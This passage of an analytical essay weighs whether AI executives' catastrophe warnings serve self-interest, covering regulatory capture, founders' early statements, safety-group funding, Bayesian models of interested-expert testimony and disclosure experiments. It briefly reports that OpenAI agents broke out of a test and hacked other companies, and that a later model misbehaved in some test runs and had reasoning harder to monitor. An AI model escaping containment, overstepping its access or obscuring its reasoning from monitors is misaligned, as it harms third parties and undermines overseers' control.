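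Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, someone could directly test the charge that its warnings are hype. If warnings of catastrophe work as advertising, the company's share price should tend to rise relative to other technology shares on days when its executives issue them.

### Distraction

Writing for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that monitors automated decision-making, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that AI executives' warnings are a distraction. Tobacco companies asked for more evidence about present harm, whereas AI executives, he says, talk about future harm so that discrimination and deepfakes look minor and only the makers seem able to control the technology.

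Kayser-Bril points to a sequence of events in Europe. A 2021 European Commission document did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed an open letter about extinction. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, repeated the letter's words in a speech and, moments later, praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. A few months later, according to Kayser-Bril, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

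The timing of the warnings is consistent with self-interest, but also with other explanations. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and changed what politicians thought AI could do. Talk of future risks also did not spare the companies from regulation. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, secure them against hackers and report serious incidents, and American technology companies have opposed the law.

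Kayser-Bril also mentions that experts for Meta and YouTube argued in court in 2026 that the evidence of addictive design was too weak to blame their products. This is the tobacco industry's method of casting doubt on evidence, applied to a present harm. But Meta seldom warns about extinction, so it can hardly be using such warnings to hide that harm. The accusation fits Google better, because it owns both YouTube and DeepMind, whose head, Demis Hassabis, has backed stronger guardrails.

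Alexander replies to both charges that experts without company jobs worry just as much. The surveys mostly support him, since company researchers and academics in the AI Impacts sample gave similar estimates. But he goes too far when he describes most respondents as academics with no company affiliation, because many professors have had company grants or jobs. Still, the companies can't have invented a fear this common outside them, though they could be exploiting it.

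### Regulatory capture

Regulated industries have often welcomed regulation. Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* (2026), a partisan commentary, notes that Chicago's large meatpackers had supported federal inspection since 1891 because it reopened European markets to them. When Congress tightened the rules in 1906, the packers mainly fought over who would pay for inspection, and the Treasury continued to pay. The economist Patrick Newman argues that the law also imposed compliance costs on their smaller competitors. The law was still a landmark in food safety, so a rule can protect both the public and the largest firms.

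Max von Thun applies the idea to AI in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. He directs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. He thinks many of the safety concerns are "very genuinely held", but he doesn't want companies to form a "safety cartel". The rivals he has in mind make open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Many of these come from China and cost less to use. In a September 2026 report, Mozilla put them just over four months behind the best closed American models. Kristy Loke, who researches Chinese AI policy at King's College London, calls the timing of the American companies' appeals to slow down "very suspicious", though she also believes they worry about the risks.

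The charge intensified after Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. He proposed that the leading companies slow down together and let outside evaluators work inside their offices. David Sacks, Donald Trump's former AI adviser, accused the companies of trying to form a cartel. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column, sides with Sacks. It points out that Amodei asked for government help with the talks "for antitrust reasons", since competition law forbids rivals to agree on how fast to develop products.

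Both a cartel and a coordinated safety pause would involve competitors agreeing to hold back, so a request for such an agreement doesn't settle whether the industry's warnings are self-interested. Whether to call the agreement a cartel depends largely on how real the danger is, which is what the warnings were about.

Whether a rule favours large developers depends on its details. A rule requiring every developer to spend $20 million a year on audits would cost Anthropic, which took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, less than 0.1% of a year's revenue. It would cost a start-up with sales of $40 million half its revenue. If the rule applied only to the largest models, most start-ups would pay nothing. The Townhall column predicts that a threshold based on model size would favour Anthropic over start-ups, but that is true only if small developers also need approval.

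Unlike audits, liability would make a company pay in proportion to the harm its products did. The same column notes that Amodei's essay never mentions liability. That is a fair criticism, since a company that sincerely fears its own product should accept a rule that makes it pay for damage.

Amodei's next proposals are harder to explain as regulatory capture. He set out five principles for legislation in a second essay on 30 November, which Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) attacks as self-serving. The principles include government power to block the training and internal use of a dangerous model, and a speed limit on AI that improves AI. Both would restrict the leading companies most, because only they have systems good enough to automate much of their own research. A speed limit would let rivals catch up if it applied only to the leaders, but it would keep the leaders in front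 if it applied to everybody.

Self-interest is clearest in the argument over open-weight models. In July 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning US policymakers about powerful Chinese open-weight models. That month, technology companies and others published a letter defending open-weight models. Anthropic did not sign it, according to Willison (2026). The company replied that it "has never advocated for a ban", but it called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers.

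The safety concern about open-weight models has a real basis, even if it also serves as an excuse. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics at the University of Staffordshire, says people can remove the training that makes an open-weight model refuse harmful requests, and she thinks the dangers of this outweigh the research benefits. A rule that held developers responsible for every modified copy would sound neutral, but closed developers could easily comply with it while open-weight developers never could.

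### What the founders said before they had companies

Alexander's second reply is that Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk gave "the exact same warnings" before they had AI companies. The original documents support this for Altman and mostly for Musk, but much less for Amodei.

In February 2015, ten months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 1* that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more likely to happen but less likely to kill everyone. In the second part, he asked governments to regulate the technology, ideally in a way that would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys".

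The post shows that Altman did not invent his worry as marketing after founding OpenAI, and that he already wanted rules that would favour some developers over others. His tone softened while OpenAI was growing quickly. In November 2023 he said he did not think humanity would go extinct, and his 2024 essay on the future of AI did not mention extinction. He would hardly have dropped the subject then if he had been using it to raise money.

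Musk said in 2014 that AI was "our biggest existential threat" and that some regulatory oversight might be needed. Alexander says Musk had no AI ventures at the time, but that isn't quite right, because he had already invested in DeepMind. But Musk also gave $10 million for research on the risks, a large sum for the field. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) puts the budgets of two of the main institutes at about $1 million a year each.

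Alexander's evidence for Amodei is a conversation in October 2013 with staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit that feared a superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. Amodei was then a biophysics researcher at Stanford with no job in technology. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, he takes the subject seriously but argues for less alarm. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI described an AI that learns to make people smile and, once it is powerful enough, covers the world in smiley faces. Amodei called this "a very strangely written AI". He suggested that many potentially world-ending systems would fail in some obvious way first, so that "we aren't threatened in the first place". In a summary that everyone present approved (MIRI, 2014), he and another guest call failures like the smiley-face example implausible.

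Amodei did not give the same warning in 2013 that he gives now, but he had become more worried by 2017, when he was working on safety at OpenAI. Alexander quotes a podcast from that year in which Amodei hoped that companies could be made to cooperate instead of racing. Amodei also hired an adviser who proposed a coalition of laboratories under an international body. That idea resembles his 2026 plan and predates Anthropic by four years.

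All this is good evidence that the three men meant what they said about the danger, but much weaker evidence about their choice of remedy. Several laws might reduce the same risk, and a sincere executive can easily persuade himself that the law that costs his company least is the best one.

### What the companies do

Alexander's last reply is that a plot to profit from fear would be "incredibly dumb". Public opinion supports him, since nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development in a national poll quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in TheZvi. But the meatpackers' example shows that asking for regulation can be clever, so it matters which laws the companies support and what they do without a law.

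Meta's political spending is consistent with its public statements. Its executives play down the risk of an AI catastrophe, and Platformer reports that the company has created four political action committees, which raise and spend money on elections, to fight state AI laws. Meta planned to spend $65 million in 2026.

OpenAI's record is more mixed. In 2024 it joined Google and Meta in opposing California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have imposed binding safety rules on the largest models. In September 2026 its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national regulation and endorsed four California bills. The industry has long wanted federal law to override state laws, and national regulation could do that. In *The Flood*, Leicht describes a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, that would adopt a version of the strictest state rules on advanced AI and in return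 cancel many other state AI laws. A company could sincerely support the bill's safety rules and still gain more from cancelling the other laws.

AI company employees published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken out of a test and hacked other companies. The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 by 2 August. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, according to TheZvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

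The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Signing cost a company nothing that quarter. It may have cost individual employees something, since they own shares, but their personal risk shrank as more of their colleagues and bosses signed.

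Actions that delay a product are better evidence of sincerity than warnings alone. Altman said the hacking had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Amodei says Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Only the companies can confirm either delay.

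The companies have also kept releasing models. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, less than two months after the hacking became public. In one of OpenAI's tests, the share of runs in which the model misbehaved fell from 18.8% to 3.4%, but OpenAI also reported that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Kayser-Bril makes a similar complaint about March 2023, when executives including Musk called for a halt to new language models and none of them halted. The companies answer that stopping alone would just let someone else take the lead. That may be true, but the same argument allows a company to keep issuing warnings indefinitely without changing its plans.

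### Who pays the people who warn

Many of the people outside the companies who warn about AI depend on donors who already believe it is dangerous. For example, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the funders of AI Impacts have included Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds. Both are part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and has come to treat AI as a leading threat to humanity.

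Critics think the funding influenced the questions in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Thomas Dietterich, who defended company sponsorship of conferences, declined to take part. He said many questions took the perspective of an "AI-doomer", and that some told respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the survey never said how extinction would happen. Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google's ethics team, noted that AI Impacts had not recruited from AI ethics conferences, whose attendees tend to study present harms.

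Katja Grace, who leads the research, replied that at least one survey ought to ask about extinction. She said that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against the risk, and that her colleagues' beliefs varied more than people think. None of the critics showed that AI Impacts had altered anyone's answers. The influence they describe is the kind companies have when they choose which questions to fund. Donors who fear extinction paid for a survey about extinction. Extinction came up far less often when the University College London team asked researchers an open question about their worries.

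Some of the donors also have a stake in the industry. Open Philanthropy's main donor is Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who invested in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, another Anthropic investor, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Townhall column reports that the first three accounts to spread Coxon's resignation statement belonged to leaders of groups with money from that fund, and that Coxon once held a scholarship from Moskovitz's foundation. Sacks makes a similar accusation about METR. Holden Karnofsky, who called the 2013 meeting with MIRI, later ran Open Philanthropy and is married to Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister and a co-founder of Anthropic.

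These ties mean that a safety group with this funding is not fully independent of the industry, and it may find Anthropic harder to criticise than Meta. But they do not show a plan to enrich Anthropic. People who feared AI would naturally have funded safety research and backed a company that promised to be careful. GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew, was already studying AI risk in 2015, six years before Anthropic was founded. Strict regulation might also reduce the value of the donors' shares.

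The dependence may grow. Leicht expects many employees of AI companies to become rich when their firms go public and to give some of the money to a handful of safety organisations in Washington. Those organisations' budgets would then rise and fall with the share prices of the companies they want the government to restrain.

### Which interest bears on which statement

| Statement | Who tends to make it | Interest it serves |
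|---|---|---|
| "This model is safe to release" | The developer | Revenue from that model |
| "Fears of catastrophe are overblown" | Meta, Nvidia and others that would lose from strict rules | Fewer rules and less public alarm |
| "AI will soon do most office work" | OpenAI, Anthropic | Customers and investment |
| "AI could kill everyone" | Some founders and staff, former staff, safety groups | A reputation for responsibility; for safety groups, grants |
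| "Open-weight models are too dangerous" | Sellers of closed models | Fewer cheap rivals |
| "Government should license or audit AI" | The leading companies, safety groups | Depends on who must pay and which other laws it replaces |

Claims about a speaker's own product or a competitor's are the most exposed to a sales motive, because the speaker gains at once if the listener agrees. The general claim that AI could kill everyone is the least exposed, because it frightens customers as well as attracting them, and Anthropic lists the possible backlash as a business risk. That claim is more exposed to selection bias, since the people who found safety organisations believe it, and so do the donors who fund them.

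When a company pairs a warning with a proposed law, people can accept the warning and still question the law. One useful check is whether the company would support the law if its own models had to meet the same standard as an open-weight rival's, and if it had to pay for the harm when its models failed.

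## How much is an interested expert's word still worth?

An interested expert is one who stands to gain or lose by what listeners conclude. Company staff gain when people believe that AI is safe, and some of the people who warn about AI gain when people worry. Ignoring all interested experts would mean ignoring nearly everyone who has worked on the most advanced models, but it would be naive to trust them as fully as experts with nothing at stake. How much less to trust them should depend on whether they offer an argument or ask listeners to take their word.

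### Arguments and testimony

Suppose an engineer at an AI company says that a model can't copy itself to outside computers because the machine it runs on has no network connection. Anyone who can inspect the machine can check this argument without knowing who pays her. If she says only that she has tested the model and it is safe, her listeners have only her testimony, so it matters a great deal whether she would have said the same about a dangerous model.

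Rejecting her argument because of her salary is an *ad hominem* fallacy, since her salary has no effect on whether the machine has a network connection. Her salary can still be a reason to discount her testimony, because testimony is evidence only to the extent that the speaker would be less likely to give it if it were false, and a salary can change how likely she would be to give false testimony.

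*Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, an essay about philosophers funded by AI companies, mocks the idea of a reader who finds an argument sound but can't accept its conclusion because the author has a grant from Anthropic. But it also points out that funding can distort philosophy without making any single argument unsound. A funded philosopher may neglect some important questions, or answer the strong objections in a few sentences and spend pages on the weak ones. Readers can check every step and still not notice what the author left out. Someone convinced by an interested expert's argument should therefore look for the best reply from somebody with a different interest.

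Many safety claims give reasons but still depend on the developer's testimony. For example, a developer might say that its model can't help anyone build a weapon because it failed all the developer's tests. That reason is good only if the tests were hard and the developer reported every result, and outsiders usually have just the developer's word for both. General reassurances depend less on trust, since critics can dispute them using public evidence.

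Even when a speaker describes the evidence, the source still matters. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, gave 97 sixth-form students in Wales dialogues to judge. In one, a man says a new drug is safe because experiments found no side effects. He mentions either one experiment or fifty, and says he read about them either in *Science* or in a circular email. The students thought his friend should find fifty experiments more convincing than one, and *Science* more convincing than the email. The extra experiments also made more difference when they came from *Science*. Hahn and colleagues had predicted this from probability theory. Fifty experiments add little if the source may have invented them.

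### Choosing between experts

Most people can't check a technical argument about AI, so they have to judge the experts instead. The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how they could do this reasonably. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a novice who hears two experts contradict each other, and lists five kinds of evidence that could help:

- the arguments the two experts give;
- agreement from other experts;
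- the judgement of people who can assess expertise, including degrees and other credentials;
- the experts' interests and biases;
- their track records.

Novices can learn something from a debate even if they can't follow the science. If one expert rebuts every point and the other rebuts none, Goldman thinks the novice can reasonably suspect that the first knows more. He admits that coaching can also produce quick, smooth answers. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts also debate well. In public arguments about AI, this gives an advantage to companies that can afford to train their spokespeople.

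Credentials don't help much in a dispute that divides Turing Award winners such as Hinton and LeCun. Levy observes that when a dispute persists, both sides usually include people with excellent credentials.

Goldman's rule about interests is cautious. If novices have excellent evidence that one expert is biased, no such evidence about the other, and nothing else to go on, they should put more trust in the unbiased one. He cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. (These were economic analyses of the drugs, rather than clinical trials.)

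Levy replies that each side in a long dispute accuses the other of bias. Climate sceptics, for example, say that climate scientists depend on grants and their colleagues' approval. The accusation isn't absurd, and Levy thinks a novice can't judge which side's interests distort its views more. He thinks all of Goldman's criteria help people extend the trust they already have, but can't show whether they trusted the right people to begin with.

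His objection carries weight in the AI debate, where company staff own shares and many safety groups depend on donors who fear extinction, so listeners can't tell from interests alone which side is right. But they can still use those interests to decide how far to change their minds after each statement. That requires knowing which way the expert's interest pushes and roughly guessing how strongly.

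Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because anybody may later be able to answer a question that only specialists can answer now. His example is a prediction of an eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether it was right, but anyone in Santa Fe on the day will be able to see. People who know no astronomy can reasonably trust an astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right.

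Events can test some claims about AI. People can check a forecast of what models will be able to do next year once the year is over, and a serious incident can refute a claim that a model was safe to release. But nobody has a track record on whether AI will wipe out humanity, and skill at building AI is a poor substitute. Levy makes a similar point about car mechanics. If your new brake pads work well, that is good evidence that the mechanic can fit them, but not that you needed them. A researcher whose models perform well has shown that she can build them, which is only weak evidence that she can tell which ones are dangerous.

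### What one reassurance is worth

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a new AI system is dangerous. An honest expert examines it. If the system is safe, there is a 90% chance she will say so. If it is dangerous, there is a 30% chance she will call it safe, because her tests miss some dangers.

Now suppose the expert works for the developer. Half the time she says "safe" whatever she has found, and the rest of the time she is as honest as the first expert. The table shows the results we would expect if each expert examined 1,000 systems like this one, 200 of them dangerous.

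| | Honest expert | Interested expert |
|---|---|---|
| Safe systems she calls safe | 720 of 800 | 760 of 800 |
| Dangerous systems she calls safe | 60 of 200 | 130 of 200 |
| Chance of danger after she says "safe" | 60 in 780, or 7.7% | 130 in 890, or 14.6% |
| Chance of danger after she gives a warning | 140 in 220, or 63.6% | 70 in 110, or 63.6% |

The honest expert's reassurance cuts the chance of danger from 20% to 7.7%, and the interested expert's cuts it to 14.6%. The interested expert's word is worth less than half as much in percentage points, but still worth something. Someone who ignores it completely is assuming that she would have said "safe" no matter what.

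The likelihood ratio measures the worth of an expert's statement by how much more likely she is to make it if it is true than if it is false. The honest expert is three times as likely to say "safe" about a safe system as about a dangerous one (90% against 30%). The interested expert is only about 1.5 times as likely (95% against 65%), because she so often clears dangerous systems. A ratio of 1 would mean that her statement carried no information.

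The example adapts a model by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in which a source is either perfectly reliable or answers at random. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) describes their model as a minimal one for a listener who knows almost nothing about how the source arrives at its answers. In the example, the expert also makes honest mistakes, and when she isn't being honest she always errs in the same direction.

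### Warnings against the speaker's interest

After a warning, the chance of danger is 63.6% whichever expert gives it. The interested expert's bias only pushes her towards saying "safe", so it can't explain a warning. This is why testimony against interest, a statement that goes against the speaker's own interests, deserves so much weight. When employees say that their own company's technology is dangerous, as several AI researchers have done, their salaries are no reason to doubt them. But the interested expert gives only 110 warnings per 1,000 systems, compared with the honest expert's 220, so an absence of warnings from company staff is weak evidence of safety.

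This result assumes that the bias suppresses true and false warnings equally. A company might instead put more pressure on staff whose warnings are well founded, because those warnings could hurt it most. If the pressure silenced half of the true warnings and none of the false ones, the chance of danger after a warning would be only 46.7%. But an employee who risks her job by speaking out might do so only when the evidence is overwhelming. If she warned about 70 of the 200 dangerous systems and only 8 of the 800 safe ones, the chance of danger after a warning would be about 90%, higher than after a warning from the honest expert. The second case seems more realistic for an employee who risks her job to speak out in public.

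The same reasoning works in reverse for experts who gain by giving warnings, such as the staff of a group whose donors fear AI. Suppose one of them gives a warning half the time regardless of what she finds, and is otherwise honest. Her warning raises the estimated chance of danger from 20% to 27.9%, far less than the honest expert's would. But if she says the system is safe, the estimate falls to 7.7%, just as if the honest expert had said so.

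People without company money can have interests too. *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* argues that academics have their own reasons to dislike AI, which has made teaching harder and may threaten their status. It cites the psychologist Paul Bloom's suggestion that asking academics about AI is like asking taxi drivers about Uber. It also argues that philosophers can more easily publish criticism of AI than praise. If so, a listener should discount a company's reassurance and also discount an academic's warning a little.

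Statements from interested experts on opposite sides nearly cancel each other out. If a company expert says "safe" and a campaigner with the opposite bias says "dangerous", a listener's estimate of the chance of danger ends up at 20.9%, almost where it started. Viewers would learn very little about the system from a television debate between the two, unless one of them made an argument that viewers could check.

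### Five experts who share one bias

Agreement among experts can be very strong evidence. If five honest experts examine the system independently and all say it is safe, the chance of danger falls to 0.1%, because each reassurance divides the odds of danger by three. Five interested experts would still bring it down to 3.6% if their biases were independent, since they would be unlikely to all be under pressure at once.

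If the five experts share one bias, their agreement is much weaker evidence. Suppose they all work for the same company, and half the time the same pressure makes all of them say "safe". The rest of the time they all speak honestly. After five reassurances, the chance of danger is 13.6%, barely lower than the 14.6% after one.

Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A listener who knows the guru's opinion learns nothing more from the followers, however many there are. Goldman also shows that a second expert's agreement can add nothing even if she isn't a blind follower, for example if she would agree with the first expert 80% of the time whether he was right or wrong. Her agreement counts only if she is more likely to agree with him when he is right than when he is wrong. If *X* and *Y* are the first and second experts' statements that a hypothesis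 *H* is true, the condition is P(*Y* | *X* and *H*) > P(*Y* | *X* and not *H*).

In the example with one shared bias, additional reassurances soon stop helping at all:

| Experts who all say "safe" | Chance of danger |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14.6% |
| 3 | 12.9% |
| 5 | 13.6% |
| 20 | 18.2% |

Once three experts have called a system safe, each further reassurance makes it slightly more likely that the system is dangerous. An honest expert raises a false alarm about one safe system in ten. Among twenty honest experts, at least one would probably do so even if the system were safe, so if all twenty call it safe, they are most likely all under pressure. This assumes that honest experts make their mistakes independently. If they all used the same test, they would make the same mistakes, and their agreement would be less suspicious but also less informative.

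AI researchers can share a bias because they have the same employer or because the same company selected them for funding. They can also rely on the same information. If five professors all find the developer's safety report convincing, their agreement is closer to one independent opinion than to five.

Levy warns that scientists' dependence on one another isn't always a flaw. A biologist relies on the theory of evolution without testing it herself, and Levy thinks only specialists can tell when such dependence is excessive. He is probably right about subtle cases, but a journalist with no technical training can ask each expert whether they examined the model themselves or relied on someone else's account, and most readers will understand why the answer matters.

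### What insiders know

Defenders of company experts can argue that independent experts often lack important information. Insiders have worked with models that nobody outside the company has seen, and they know which tests a model failed and what the company changed afterwards. An outside professor may have to rely on the released version and the company's own description of it. On this view, always preferring the professor means ignoring the best information available.

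The example supports this argument up to a point. Suppose an insider is right more often than the first two experts. When she speaks honestly, she calls 95% of safe systems and only 10% of dangerous ones "safe". She has the same bias as before, so half the time she says "safe" regardless. An honest outsider knows less, and calls 80% of safe systems and 50% of dangerous ones "safe".

| Expert | Chance of danger after "safe" | Chance of danger after a warning |
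|---|---|---|
| Insider who is biased half the time | 12.4% | 81.8% |
| Honest but poorly informed outsider | 13.5% | 38.5% |
| The same insider without the bias | 2.6% | 81.8% |

The biased insider's reassurance is slightly more informative than the outsider's, so knowledge can make up for a serious conflict of interest. But if the insider said "safe" regardless more than about 57% of the time, the outsider's reassurance would be more informative.

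Knowledge can also help only so much. Even if the insider never made an honest mistake, her bias would still lead her to clear half of the dangerous systems, and the chance of danger after her reassurance would be 11.1%. Hahn and colleagues describe this as a general feature of partly reliable sources. Stronger evidence from such a source moves a listener's belief only up to a point. Hiring better scientists will therefore soon stop adding to a company's credibility unless the company also reduces their bias.

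The insider's knowledge is most valuable when she gives a warning. Her warning raises the estimated probability of danger to 81.8%, while the outsider's raises it only to 38.5%, because a poorly informed person raises many false alarms. An agreement that stops employees from criticising their company therefore suppresses the most informative statements they could make.

Listeners can consult both the insider and the outsider. If both say "safe" and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance of danger falls to 8.1%, close to the 7.7% after a reassurance from the well-informed honest expert. The outsider would help less if she relied on information from the insider's company.

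### Reputation and the law

Another defence is that experts who speak as authorities can lose their reputations if they turn out to be wrong. Goodwin, quoted in Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, compares an appeal to expert authority to a bond, which gives the public "some reason to trust" the expert. Mizrahi is more sceptical and asks why anyone should assume that an expert's judgement is evidence at all.

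AI companies have a lot to lose too. If a company calls a model safe and the model then causes serious harm, customers may leave and victims may sue. A publicly traded company may also have to answer to shareholders if it misled them about a risk. If such pressures reduced the interested expert's bias from a half to a fifth, her reassurance would lower the chance of danger to 10.7% instead of 14.6%.

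The risk of being proved wrong makes an expert's word more credible only if somebody can discover the error while she still has something to lose. That is plausible for a specific reassurance about a chatbot that millions of people use, since many faults would show up within weeks. It is much less plausible for the claim that AI will not threaten humanity in the coming decades. The expert may have retired by the time people can judge that claim, and if AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to hold her responsible.

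The threat of lawsuits can also make bias worse. A memo that calls a model dangerous could help the people suing its developer, so a cautious lawyer may advise staff not to write one, much as the Brown & Williamson lawyer did in 1986. Courts can punish a false statement about which tests a company ran more easily than a mistaken opinion that a risk is low.

### How large is the bias?

All of these results depend on an invented number for the expert's bias, which a listener rarely knows. This is the most serious objection to the calculation, but it has a limited effect when someone hears just one reassurance. If the interested expert is as unbiased as the honest one, the chance of danger after a reassurance is 7.7%. If the bias is total, the chance stays at 20%. Any other bias of this kind gives a result in between.

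To evaluate a single statement, a listener needs only an average estimate of how often the expert is biased. Someone who thinks the expert is equally likely to be biased 10% or 90% of the time gets the same 14.6% as someone who is sure the figure is 50%. This no longer holds when one person makes many statements or several experts share a bias, because agreement among the statements is then also evidence about how often they are biased.

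Evidence from other fields can help with the guess. If company money acts like the bias in the example, it removes a share of the unfavourable conclusions, and comparing sponsored with independent work shows how large that share is. The table makes this comparison for the cancer-drug reports that Goldman cites, the Cochrane review of drug trials, and Barnes and Bero's study of articles on passive smoking.

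| Source of the estimate | Unfavourable conclusions, independent work | Unfavourable conclusions, company-linked work | Share that disappears | Chance of danger after "safe" in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug trials, if half of independent trials are unfavourable | 50% | 36.5% | 27% | 11.7% |
| Economic analyses of cancer drugs | 38% | 5% | 87% | 18.7% |
| Reviews of passive smoking | 87% | 6% | 93% | 19.3% |

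An interested expert's reassurance is worth most of what an honest expert's would be if the bias is as small as in drug trials, but almost nothing if it is as large as in the passive-smoking reviews. None of these figures comes from AI, and some of the gap between industry-funded and independent findings may have innocent causes. But the figures can't all be right for AI safety research, so how much a listener trusts company reassurances should depend largely on which of these fields AI safety research most resembles.

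The listener mainly needs to know how often funded researchers would call a dangerous system "safe." It matters little whether the funder chose researchers who were already inclined to reassure or persuaded others to be.

Listening for longer doesn't reveal the size of the bias either. Merdes and colleagues simulated listeners who heard ten reports from a source and adjusted their trust in it according to how well each report fitted what they already believed. Their beliefs were hardly more accurate than those of listeners whose trust never changed. When the source was usually wrong, listeners who mildly trusted it at first did not find out, because its reports were consistent with one another. By the same logic, a company that keeps repeating that its models are safe may become more convincing even if it is no more reliable than before.

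Merdes and colleagues conclude that these methods can't solve the problem when a source has no record of relevant past predictions. Claims about extinction will never have such a record, but claims about particular models could if somebody recorded what each developer said at every release and compared it with what users and outside testers later found.

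## Does learning who paid change what the public believes?

Disclosure rules are based on the assumption that people who learn about an expert's financial tie will trust the expert less, and by a sensible amount. Researchers have tested this on doctors, students and blog readers, with mixed results. Nobody seems to have tested it with claims about AI safety.

### Doctors who read about company-funded trials

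Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, asked 269 American doctors to judge summaries of trials of three made-up drugs. Each doctor read three summaries. The trials varied in rigor. Some summaries named a large drug company as the funder, some the US National Institutes of Health, and some no funder.

The doctors could tell rigorous trials from weak ones, but they also rated trials lower when a company had funded them. MDedge, a medical news site, reports that their odds of prescribing a drug were 32% lower when a company had funded the trial than when no funder was named, and half as high as when the NIH had funded it. If half the doctors would have prescribed a drug when the summary named no funder, about 40% would have prescribed it when the summary named a company.

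Two later experiments found no clear effect. In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014) gave each of 354 French general practitioners a summary of one of 75 real company-funded trials. A third of the doctors saw no funding information or financial ties, a third saw the funder's name, and a third saw both the funder's name and the authors' financial ties. On a scale from 0 to 10, doctors who saw both were 0.4 points less confident in the trial's conclusions than those who saw neither. That difference could easily be chance, but the study was designed to detect only a large effect, and its data are consistent with a drop of up to 1.3 points.

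*The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* reports an experiment in which Dutch psychiatrists judged a trial of a fictitious drug. Disclosing company funding did not change how reliable or relevant they found the results, even though they were critical of the drug industry. Psychiatrists who took company money or received visits from sales representatives found the trial more credible than the others did.

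The American doctors may have reacted more strongly because they were thinking about funding. As NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) mentions, they knew that the trials were invented and that the researchers were studying funding disclosure. The French doctors knew neither. A reader who learns halfway through a news story that a professor has a Google grant is more like the French doctors, so general distrust of technology companies may not make the reader doubt the professor's claim.

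### Advisers who disclose

Disclosure can also change what the adviser says. *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain's doctoral dissertation, describes two experiments he ran with George Loewenstein and Don Moore. In the first, 147 students played advisers or listeners. Advisers examined a jar of coins up close and suggested its value. Listeners, who saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, then guessed the value and earned more if they were close. Some advisers earned more when the listener guessed accurately, and others when the listener guessed too high. Some listeners whose advisers earned more from high guesses read a note explaining how the adviser was paid.

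The second experiment, with 261 people, used the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Advisers knew the tax valuations and recent prices of similar homes. Each adviser had the same listener for all four houses, and those who had to disclose did so in handwriting.

| Averages | Adviser paid for accuracy, disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
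|---|---|---|---|
| Coins: adviser's suggestion (true value $18.16) | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Coins: listener's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Coins: size of listener's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Houses: adviser's suggestion (true price about $190,400) | $204,640 | $236,138 | $255,394 |
| Houses: listener's guess | $203,835 | $221,209 | $229,605 |
| Houses: listener's earnings per house | $1.86 | $1.37 | $0.87 |

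Advisers with a conflict of interest exaggerated more when they had to disclose it, and listeners did not discount the advice enough to make up for this. In an experiment on house prices, disclosure raised the average suggested price by about $19,300, but listeners increased their discount by only about $14,400. Listeners who were told about the conflict earned over a third less than those who were not.

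The coin experiment is harder to interpret. Listeners who read the disclosure guessed $18.14 on average, almost exactly the true value, because students tended to underestimate the jars and the exaggerated advice offset this. Their individual guesses were nonetheless further off than those of listeners who did not read it. The house experiment avoids this problem because the advisers' own estimates were, if anything, too high.

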